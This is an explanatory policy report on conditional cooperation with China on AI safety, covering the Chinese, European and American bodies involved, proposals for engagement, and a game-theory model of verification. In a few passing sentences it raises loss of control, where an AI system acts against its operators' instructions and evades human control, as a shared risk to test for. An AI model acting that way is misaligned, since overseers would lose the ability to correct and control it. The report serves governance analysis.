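# Conditional cooperation with China on AI safety and governance: forms of engagement and how commitments are verified

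## Who the parties are and what they want from each other

Conditional cooperation with China on artificial intelligence (AI) starts, grows or continues only if China does specified things in return. It is an option for governments that compete with China for the economic and military benefits of AI but face some of the same dangers from it. The European Union (EU), its member states and the United States are all in that position, though they want different things from the Chinese government and have different means of getting them.

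Most of the diplomacy concerns frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models of their time. Some developers run such a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. Training and running models takes compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. The United States uses export controls to keep its best AI chips out of China. These laws forbid companies to sell listed goods abroad without a government licence.

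### The Chinese state

The Communist Party holds political power in China, and the ministries that foreign officials meet need its approval for anything important. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, mapped the relevant bodies after the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, but cautioned that outsiders see little of their internal politics. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* covers similar material with more emphasis on rank. Six civilian bodies matter most.

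| Body | Role in AI | What it could plausibly promise |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; registers generative AI services | Testing and registration duties for companies in China |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries | A position that several ministries share; plans for compute |
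| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Oversees industrial uses; co-signs the CAC's rules | Industry standards and certification |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research; advises the leadership on science | Joint research and conditions on funding |
| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls and trade measures | Export licences, unless a higher body steps in |
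| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in talks | Diplomatic texts, without power over the other ministries |

A promise about testing models would mean most if it came from the CAC, which already makes developers register generative AI services and test them before release. Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission above it. But the CAC focuses on domestic matters, and its officials have little experience of technical talks with foreigners. The foreign ministry has the diplomats, but Asia Society judges that it lacks technical capacity and the rank to direct the agencies that run AI policy. Sheehan finds the same problem throughout the system. The people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, while senior officials often lack the experience or the wish to talk. A foreign government that wants China to keep a promise should therefore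 want both the regulator and the diplomats in the Chinese delegation.

The NDRC might be able to bring the other bodies together. It took on a coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the leadership never announced the arrangement, and Sheehan could not establish how well it works. None of the six bodies can bind the People's Liberation Army, which reports to the leadership through a separate channel.

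### Chinese advisers, laboratories and companies

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the body foreign experts are most likely to meet, but it has less authority than its name suggests. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States and others created from 2023 to study and test advanced models. In 2024 the American government was preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Parts of the bureaucracy then competed for control of the new body, and settled on an association of existing organisations. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described this arrangement days before the association launched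 at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, with some advice to the government at home. It does not test models itself, though several members do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that its Chinese name describes it as a "network", and that its address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its relationship to the state is unclear. It is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan heard that it comes under the NDRC. Any influence it has comes from the people involved, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council. They can explain a foreign proposal to the leadership and report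 back, but they cannot commit anyone to it.

Two of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are state-backed laboratories that do research and evaluate models. They can make commitments only about their own conduct. The Beijing academy is on the American Entity List, a register of organisations to which companies may not export controlled goods without a licence, which would make its presence in official talks awkward.

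Private developers such as DeepSeek build many of the models that worry foreign governments. These companies can also make promises about their own behaviour. Concordia AI (2025), a consultancy that follows Chinese AI safety, reported that 17 companies had endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments. But a company cannot promise what its government will permit, because it needs the CAC's clearance to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the state can change the terms.

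### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, which is mostly about accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is mostly about attackers. Translators have to choose one or give both, as Sheehan does in writing of a new "AI Safety/Security Working Group" at TC260, the standards committee under the CAC. CnAISDA's Chinese name refers to research on AI development and *anquan*, which could be translated as "security" as faithfully as "safety".

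The confusion over *anquan* matters once somebody makes a promise. For most of the past five years, the CAC's main concern about AI models was what it calls "content security", meaning whether their output would upset the state's controls on online speech. A Chinese official could therefore truthfully report that a model had passed its *anquan* tests when those tests covered forbidden political content but not weapons. Singer and colleagues found both kinds of test among CnAISDA's members. Some check for answers that damage China's national image, and others check whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals.

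The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an agreement to cooperate on "AI *anquan*" might also cover defence against hackers or protection of the state. Britain added to the confusion in 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, since both names would normally use *anquan* in Chinese. Negotiators can avoid most of this confusion by specifying the hazard they mean and the test they expect, and using the general word only in the preamble.

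### The European Union and the United States

In Europe, who can make a commitment depends on the subject. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs trade policy and negotiates agreements with the member states' authorisation, so an offer about market rules can come from it. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, including Chinese models on the European market, under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The office can compare testing methods with a foreign regulator, but it has no mandate to make foreign policy. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, conducts dialogues and staffs the embassies, but it cannot bind the Union on its own. Member states set the common foreign policy together, usually by unanimity. They keep control of their armed forces and national security, and they issue export licences. An offer about chip-making equipment therefore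 needs national governments. The Dutch government, for example, decides whether ASML may ship its advanced chip-making machines to China.

Since a 2019 strategy paper, the EU has described China as at once a partner on shared aims such as climate change, a competitor for markets and technological leadership, and a systemic rival that promotes a different model of government. The EU's ambassador in Beijing, Jorge Toledo, repeated this description in May 2026, according to the Brussels Times' *EU warns China dialogue is vital but not enough on key divisions* (2026). He listed European grievances from subsidies and raw materials to human rights and Russia's war against Ukraine, and added that "dialogue alone is not enough".

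The formula is accurate enough as a description, but it gives officials little help with AI, which falls under all three headings, and it has no rule for when they conflict. Tom Abram, a French researcher interviewed in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), would treat AI governance, like climate, as a field for partnership. Abram also concedes that Europe is in a weak position because it depends on the United States for much of its hardware and software and on China for parts of the supply chain. Europe's best asset is a market large enough that foreign companies may have to accept its rules.

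In the United States the president decides, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads on AI with China because the subject grew out of the trade talks. The Commerce Department controls chip exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before they release the most capable models. The American side therefore has a version of what Asia Society calls China's "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test a model cannot give orders about it. An American promise that every frontier model will undergo government testing would depend on the companies' consent.

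American commitments to talk have also been short-lived. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames the lapse on the channel's staffing: generalist diplomats and security officials, with no technical institution to support them.

Each side's requests are fairly modest so far. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the American government expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and to have a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. The American government does not want common rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted President Donald Trump's warning that regulation could hamper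 innovation with Xi's call for human control. China's government wants a leading role in writing the rules, preferably through the United Nations or an AI organisation it has proposed to host in Shanghai. Abram adds that it wants norms that do not disturb the Party's rule and that limit the reach of human rights.

### Shared risks and conflicting interests

Some AI dangers threaten both China and its competitors. A terrorist or criminal group could use a model to develop a weapon or attack a power grid. An AI system could fail by accident in a hospital or a bank. People could also lose control of a capable system and be unable to stop it from acting against their instructions. In each case the damage can cross borders no matter who built the model, so each government benefits from the other's precautions even if it distrusts the other on everything else.

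The United States, China, the EU and others endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. This statement of shared concern described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" but created no binding duties. In September 2025, TC260 and a state cybersecurity centre published the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as well as loss of control.

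It is harder to judge how far the Chinese leadership acts on these worries. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official and other statements, including Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that wants international limits on advanced AI, chose the statements to show Chinese willingness, so they are weak evidence of priorities. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that the government put growth first and backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in global discussions. When reports suggested that China might restrict access to its open models, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether the motive was fear of unsafe AI or fear of leaking know-how.

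On other matters, most plainly chips, one side's gain is largely the other's loss. Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could license was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened the limits and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China is building its own chip industry, and Bessent noted that it had ordered few H200s.

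Military use also divides them, since each side's armed forces want an advantage over the other's. Their positions overlap narrowly on human control. Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent said that Xi and Trump had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in all major military operations. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account of the meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but mentions no such military agreement.

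The parties have less room to cooperate on information control and human rights. Abram describes social stability and the Party's control of information as the main aims of Chinese AI regulation, with individual rights a clearly lower priority. European law starts from those rights. A European regulator can learn from a Chinese agency's work on labelling AI-generated content without accepting the censorship that the agency also enforces.

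On some subjects, the two governments have both shared and conflicting interests. Both fear criminals with AI hacking tools, yet American officials accuse China of cyber operations against American infrastructure, and Bessent called America's lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Testing presents the same difficulty, because Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and in Washington that can sound like a request for the technology. Asia Society considers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse the more promising place to begin, because neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons.

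### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: The United States, China, the EU and others endorse the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: CnAISDA makes its first appearance, beside the Paris AI summit.
- July 2025: China publishes a Global AI Governance Action Plan.
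- September 2025: Chinese standards bodies add detail on extreme risks to their AI Safety Governance Framework.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and a new government dialogue on AI follows from the summit.
- June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary government testing of frontier models.
- July 2026: Xi warns of loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- September 2026: After a Washington summit the two governments announce a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.
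- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department tightens its limits on China's access to AI chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year.

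## Proposed principles for engaging China on AI

Proposals for dealing with China on AI range from regular meetings of experts to a treaty that would stop the training of more powerful models. Most call for governments to keep talking to China, but they differ on whether a government should make its own safety measures, or the benefits it offers, conditional on what China does.

### Selective engagement in Europe

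MERICS, a Berlin research institute that specialises in China, published Stec's *Resilient engagement playbook* for European governments in late 2025. The playbook argued that engagement with China should be safe, smart and selective. China had recently restricted rare earth exports, and the Dutch government had taken control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner. Stec expected engagement in these conditions to help more often with crisis management and coexistence than with long-term cooperation.

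To engage China safely, a government should assess the risks and downsides of a meeting beforehand. According to Stec, the Chinese government has used diplomatic visits to divide EU members, control the public account of the talks and make countries delay measures against China until after the visit. A government should therefore keep those measures on schedule and publish its aims both before and right after the meeting.

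Smart engagement has a clear purpose. A minister might go to Beijing to seek an agreement, but also to deter something, pass on information or see how Chinese officials react. Stec also wants ministries to coordinate with each other, with the EU and with trusted partners, since the Chinese government is more likely to hesitate if several countries deliver the same message. Companies and universities have their own dealings with China, so governments should consult them too.

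Stec lists the conditions for cooperation under "selective". Cooperation should depend on stated results with dates (benchmarks) that outsiders can verify. Agreements should be modular, so the parties can expand or suspend one part without affecting the rest. They should also contain snap-back clauses, which automatically withdraw a benefit if China fails to deliver. Stec would use milestones to tie progress on Europe's priorities to progress on China's. Ideally China would announce its commitments publicly, though Stec expects international opinion to have only a limited effect. None of these conditions applies to crisis communication, which Stec considers essential even when relations are bad.

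The playbook covers China policy in general and mentions AI only in passing, so officials would have to adapt it. A useful benchmark would be a promise that the Cyberspace Administration of China will publish, by a given date, the biological-weapons tests that models must pass before registration. "Stricter safety testing" would be too vague to use. A modular agreement could separate warnings about AI incidents from exchanges on testing, so that a dispute over tests would not interrupt the warnings. Snap-back clauses, which work for tariffs because a government can reimpose them, are harder to adapt to AI. A government that has explained how it tests for dangerous capabilities can only withhold further explanations.

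Europeans disagree about how far to link issues when dealing with China. *The EU-China relationship* (Shea, 2026) describes a camp that favours linkage, which means using concessions in one field to win action in another, such as trade for human rights. Others would keep issues separate so that commercial disputes do not derail work on shared dangers. Shea wants no single issue to override the rest, but also wants the EU to press China for "clear, measurable commitments" backed by staff and budgets. AI safety appears in Shea's ten principles only as one item on a long list of possible joint projects.

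Rebecca Arcesati, also of MERICS, dealt with frontier AI directly in a chapter of di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), an EU-funded collection of European and Chinese papers. Arcesati thinks major agreements between the EU and China are unachievable and proposes starting with experts. Scientists and policy advisers from both sides already hold unofficial "Track 2" talks, but these cannot commit a government and rarely influence policy. The European Commission has presented AI cooperation as something for democracies, so contact with China can look improper, and the Chinese government strictly controls its scientists' exchanges. Arcesati therefore asks political leaders to publicly endorse the talks.

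European officials also need to know more about Chinese AI. Arcesati argues that misconceptions about China's digital surveillance contributed to the EU's ban on social scoring, the use of AI to rate people's behaviour. A justified rejection of abusive practices then became a barrier to almost any contact with China on AI. The European AI Office should study advanced Chinese models and talk to companies like DeepSeek, though it does not yet have the resources of Britain's AI Security Institute.

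The subjects that Arcesati recommends are narrow:

- preparations for emergencies
- frameworks for testing models
- funding for research on safety and verification
- measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities
- good practice in assessing risks

Arcesati thinks Europe and China can do little more than exchange complaints about hacking, because several EU members have attributed attacks to the Chinese government. Even joint work on testing could give away technology with military uses or expose weaknesses in a rival's systems. Arcesati proposes no benchmarks or penalties for these talks, and they would give China few benefits that Europe could later withdraw.

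### Safety measures in parallel

American writers have gone further in separating safety from bargaining. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would test models and build safeguards because its own security requires them, whatever the other did. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now and would treat any that emerged as a bonus.

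The two governments would still talk, both to help each other build safer systems and to learn what precautions each is taking. Without that information, leaders on both sides are likely to assume that their rival is racing ahead without precautions.

American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, while Chinese officials know more about running a system of compulsory registration and testing. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from the mechanisms of Chinese regulation without copying its controls on speech.

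Some of this knowledge could also help a developer build a more powerful model. Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that do much more for safety than for capability, such as a hypothetical one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Researchers have no common scale for measuring safety in percentages, so officials would have to judge each technique separately. If the details seemed too risky to share, they could discuss general approaches instead.

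Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other. American officials cannot simply believe Chinese counterparts who say they take a risk "very seriously", but detailed discussion often reveals whether anyone has thought hard about it. This evidence is useful but fairly weak because, as Sheehan concedes, officials who understand a risk may still do nothing about it.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action and propose an agenda for it in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They propose regular exchanges between technical experts in government agencies, starting with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test for these risks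 before release and how they reduce them.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep three subjects off the agenda: American chip controls, Chinese access to restricted American models, and pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models. Chinese officials would see a demand to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back their industry, and the American government itself encourages such models. The experts could still work on making open models more secure.

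MacCarthy and Schonander cite as a precedent the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's.

Some other American experts want more than this. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, hopes for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until regular contact has built some trust.

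They also want senior officials and technical experts in both delegations. Asia Society blamed the failure of the 2024 Geneva channel on a lack of technical support, but MacCarthy and Schonander say the delegations were mismatched. The United States sent a technical team led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

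### Preparing for a joint slowdown

Parallel action might make models safer, but it might not slow their development. Some researchers and company leaders fear that AI will soon automate so much AI research that safety work cannot keep up. They doubt that any company or country will slow down alone.

One response is to prepare for a deal before either government is ready to make one. RAND, an American think tank, published a paper on this in 2026. Its premise is that the United States benefits from "preserving strategic optionality" for later engagement with China, according to *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a summary on the public discussion site Society Speaks. The paper suggests five lines of effort for doing so. An official could support this kind of planning without expecting China to agree to anything soon.

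In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a related request in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It does not name China, but it states that "each company—and country" is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague.

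The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown or suggest what China should give or receive. Some were more specific in their own statements. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, called for international coordination that others could verify.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and then set out a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

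1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Global coordination would require other governments to take part. Amodei does not insist that the steps happen strictly in order.

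*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) names China and describes the third step as coordination on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It welcomes the planned Chinese-American channel for incidents but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The essays therefore support cooperation with China on safety without offering it chips in return.

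In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept an agreement on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be prepared to throttle Chinese AI development, and should use that threat to obtain a deal that slows both countries. They would give up the throttling in exchange for an agreement, whereas Amodei would keep export controls in place during cooperation.

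The most demanding proposal, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can proceed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and restricts dangerous research. People could keep using today's beneficial applications. Because the parties do not trust each other, the proposal relies heavily on verification. MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, want a minimum of trust before governments even discuss limits on releasing models.

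### Chinese proposals

China's main official proposals, the Global AI Governance Action Plan and a World AI Cooperation Organization, are global, but Chinese academics and think tanks have made more specific suggestions for Europe.

A professor at Tongji University in Shanghai proposed four principles for EU-China cooperation on AI in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, in July 2025. The EU and China would hold a regular high-level dialogue on AI governance, with a joint task force. They would align their standards more closely, including how they classify risks and test models. They would coordinate their positions in the United Nations and the G20, and encourage their companies to cooperate. The professor also proposed a joint centre to assess AI risks, look for security weaknesses and give early warning of misuse.

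The centre is the most practical of these ideas, because European and Chinese specialists could examine the same model and compare results. But the article does not explain who would supply the models or what would happen if one side withheld information. It also presents EU-China cooperation as a way to resist an American attempt to dominate the rules, so a European government that wanted the technical work could end up siding against the United States.

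The Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank, wrote the Chinese contribution on digital rules to the di Carlo volume. The contribution covers cross-border data flows, with TikTok as the main example, so only part of it applies to frontier AI. CCG suggests that governments recognise each other's data-protection systems if they offer equivalent protection, even where the laws differ. Independent bodies would audit and certify companies, which would not have to reveal all their source code. A new council, perhaps under the United Nations, could mediate disputes.

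CCG also insists that governments should judge companies by the same standards regardless of nationality. This would benefit Chinese companies that face special scrutiny in Europe. A European security agency might object that nationality matters because a home government may be able to compel a company to hand over data. Even so, CCG has gone further than the *China Daily* article in suggesting how outsiders could check compliance.

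Chinese and European experts have found some common ground on military AI. *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports on four unofficial meetings the center held in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation body. In one exercise, participants considered what might happen if a military AI system mistook a civilian ship for something else. They recommended a gradual approach that starts with technical faults such as bias and unreliability. They also recommended better information exchange when incidents occur, and suggested inviting defence and foreign-policy officials to observe future meetings.

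### The case for keeping ahead first

Opponents of a deal with China tend to argue that the United States and its allies should protect their lead first. Chhabra, who led the American team in Geneva, took this position for Anthropic at a Senate hearing in December 2025. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies already had a substantial lead in compute and mainly needed to avoid wasting it. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that does not make its argument wrong.

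This is an argument against selling chips to China, but it does not rule out talks. Similarly, MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, as saying that even an escalation of controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

A stronger objection is that nobody could enforce an agreement to slow down. Amodei raised this objection in January 2026, arguing that AI has so much economic and military value that authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop. The September essay shows more willingness to try but still treats verification as a serious obstacle.

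Others distrust the institutions that China proposes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, found the content of China's plans familiar and called the design of the new organisation "the point". On this reading, a government that joined to discuss safety would also help China build an institution in which China had unusual influence. Governments could avoid this by talking to China directly or through existing bodies.

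### Where the proposals conflict

The table compares the proposals that say most about how engagement would work.

| Proposal | Purpose | What the sides exchange | Does action depend on the other side? | How anyone checks | If the other side fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stec | Protect European interests and limit crises | Progress on each side's priorities | Cooperation does; crisis contact does not | Dated benchmarks that outsiders can verify | Suspend part of the agreement or withdraw a benefit |
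| Arcesati | Build expert understanding of frontier risks | Knowledge of testing, emergencies and good practice | No stated condition | Europe studies Chinese models itself | No stated penalty |
| Sheehan | Safer models and better mutual awareness | Testing methods, threat information and regulatory experience | No | Officials judge how well the other side understands a risk | Continue domestic measures; leave if China wants only chip concessions |
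| MacCarthy and Schonander | Common understanding of a few technical risks | Methods of testing and reducing risk | No | No formal check | Continue domestic measures |
| RAND, as summarised by Society Speaks | Keep later engagement possible | Planning comes before any exchange | Planning does not | Does not arise during planning | The option remains unused |
| Amodei | Pace AI progress while democracies stay ahead | Coordination on safety, without chips | Company measures do not; global coordination does | Evaluators inside companies; checks abroad remain difficult | Export controls are already in place |
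| Scher and colleagues | Prevent premature superintelligence | Limits on training and research | Yes | Verification under the agreement | Other parties lose the assurance behind their restraint |
| Tongji professor in China Daily | Closer EU-China partnership | Policy views, standards and risk assessments | No stated condition | A joint centre would assess models | No stated penalty |
| CCG in di Carlo | Equal treatment and easier data flows | Recognition of each other's rules | Yes, recognition is mutual | Independent audits and certification | A council could mediate |

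Several of these proposals are compatible. A European government could test every powerful model on its market to protect its own citizens, as Sheehan's reasoning implies, and also follow Stec by making funding for a joint research project conditional on Chinese benchmarks. Stec's conditions concern what Europe offers China, so they give Europe no reason to neglect its own safety.

The conflict arises when a safety measure means giving up an advantage. A government gains from testing whether a model helps terrorists even if China does not run the same test, but it may lose ground if it stops training larger models and China continues. Arcesati observes that "nobody is willing to exercise restraint" without assurance that the adversary will do the same. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational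 choice for both countries, but each would still need to know that the restraint was mutual. Sheehan acknowledges that parallel action might not be enough as the technology develops.

The proposals also conflict over whether to bargain. Stec wants progress on China's priorities to come in return for China's progress on European ones, and Goldstein and Salib would make the exchange explicit. Sheehan thinks a government that pursues safety as a concession to foreigners will do so half-heartedly, and MacCarthy and Schonander would rule out such a trade altogether. A negotiator cannot follow both approaches in the same talks, because once chips are on offer, Chinese officials have a reason to hold back safety measures until they know what they would get in return.

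Better verification might make governments more willing to accept limits. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that it could widen the range of cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. For now, official policy is closer to the modest proposals. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that, apart from the planned incident channel, the Washington summit in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement.

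## When making cooperation conditional works

Conditional cooperation can give Chinese officials a reason to keep a promise, but it can also fail. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when each is likely.

### Conditional cooperation and its neighbours

A government makes cooperation conditional when it says in advance what it will provide, what the other side must do to receive it, and what will stop if the other side does not comply. Advance notice is essential because it gives the other side an incentive to comply. A government may have good reasons to cancel a research programme after a quarrel, but if it gave no warning, the other side had no such incentive.

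| Arrangement | What a government does | If the other side does not act | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | Offers a benefit for a stated action | The benefit stops or never starts | Research funding continues while China publishes test results |
| Parallel action | Reduces a risk for its own reasons | It carries on | Each country tests its own models for help with weapons |
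| Unconditional exchange | Shares something because it gains when others have it | It carries on | A warning about a flaw in widely used software |
| Linkage | Trades a concession in one field for action in another | It withholds the concession | Looser chip controls for stricter safety rules |
| Sanctions | Imposes a cost until the other side changes its conduct | The cost remains | A ban on exports to a particular laboratory |

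These categories overlap. Linkage is a kind of conditional cooperation if the parties agree on the terms beforehand, and losing a benefit can feel like a sanction to a side that has come to rely on it. Salib's proposed deal combines a threat to throttle Chinese AI with an offer to stop.

Even enemies can cooperate unconditionally. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, former Biden official Chris McGuire said that the Americans and the Russians quietly cooperated during their nuclear rivalry on locks that require a code to arm a nuclear weapon. Both governments wanted to keep the weapons from thieves and rogue officers, so neither needed a concession in return.

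### The argument for conditions

The argument has four premises:

1. Both sides do better if both restrain themselves than if neither does.
2. Each side would do better still by cheating while the other keeps its word.
3. The other side is likely enough to notice the cheating.
4. The response costs the cheater more than the cheating gained.

If the first premise is false, the two sides have nothing to agree on. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) gives the examples of AI that finds unknown software flaws for an attack and AI that persuades people to become spies. Both governments fear that an adversary will use these tools, but neither is likely to give up its own. Conditions are unnecessary if the second premise is false, because each side will restrain itself anyway.

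The other two premises depend on a government's ability to distinguish cooperation from cheating and to respond in a way that reaches the cheater. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls these abilities recognition and control.

Game theorists study the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat without knowing the other's choice. Whatever the other does, each player does better by cheating, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. Both would be expected to cheat if they played only once, but when they play repeatedly, each can respond to the other's cheating in later rounds.

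*The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006; first published in 1984) reported on computer tournaments in which programs played this game repeatedly. The most robust program cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. It never cheated first, answered cheating immediately, and returned to cooperation when its opponent did, and opponents could easily work out its strategy. A government can imitate it by publishing its terms, responding promptly to a breach, and restoring the benefit once the other side complies. However, governments often cannot see each other's moves as the programs could, and research on arms races gives only weak support to the idea that states reciprocate in this way.

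### A worked example

Suppose two governments agree not to train AI models above a certain size. In each round, say a year, a government receives R if both comply and P if the agreement has broken down. A government that cheats in secret receives T. The weight d measures how much the next round matters compared with this one. It is low if leaders are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last. The other side detects cheating in any one round with probability q.

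A government that complies expects R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. One that cheats receives T until the other side finds out, and P for ever after. The value of cheating, V, is therefore:

V = T + d[(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − d)]

Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The top of the fraction grows with the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom grows with how much a government loses in each round after the agreement ends. In the table, R is 3 and P is 1.

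| Payoff from cheating (T) | Weight on the next round (d) | Detection needed per round | Detection needed with a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.6 | Impossible | Impossible |

When governments are patient and the gain from cheating is modest, the agreement holds even if inspectors catch a violation in only one round out of nine. If governments are impatient, inspectors must catch it in two rounds out of three. A larger gain from cheating quadruples the required detection rate, and if governments are also impatient, no inspection system can sustain the agreement.

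A race for AI could be the worst of these cases. If leaders believe that the first country to automate AI research will win permanently, they will see a huge prize and little reason to fear later retaliation. One laboratory head told Mallaby a few years ago that the United States only had to slow China down for three or four years to end the race. Mallaby now thinks this is far too simple, because companies need time to put AI to use even after the models can improve themselves. Werbach finds the same disagreement in Washington, where the Biden administration treated AI as a race the country could lead and the Trump administration treats it as one to win. An inspection system that satisfies people who expect a long competition could seem useless to those who expect one country to win permanently.

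The example also assumes that cheating yields the same gain in every round. At a detection rate of 0.44, a violation lasts a little over two rounds on average. If two rounds are enough to win the race outright, ending the agreement after detection would be too late.

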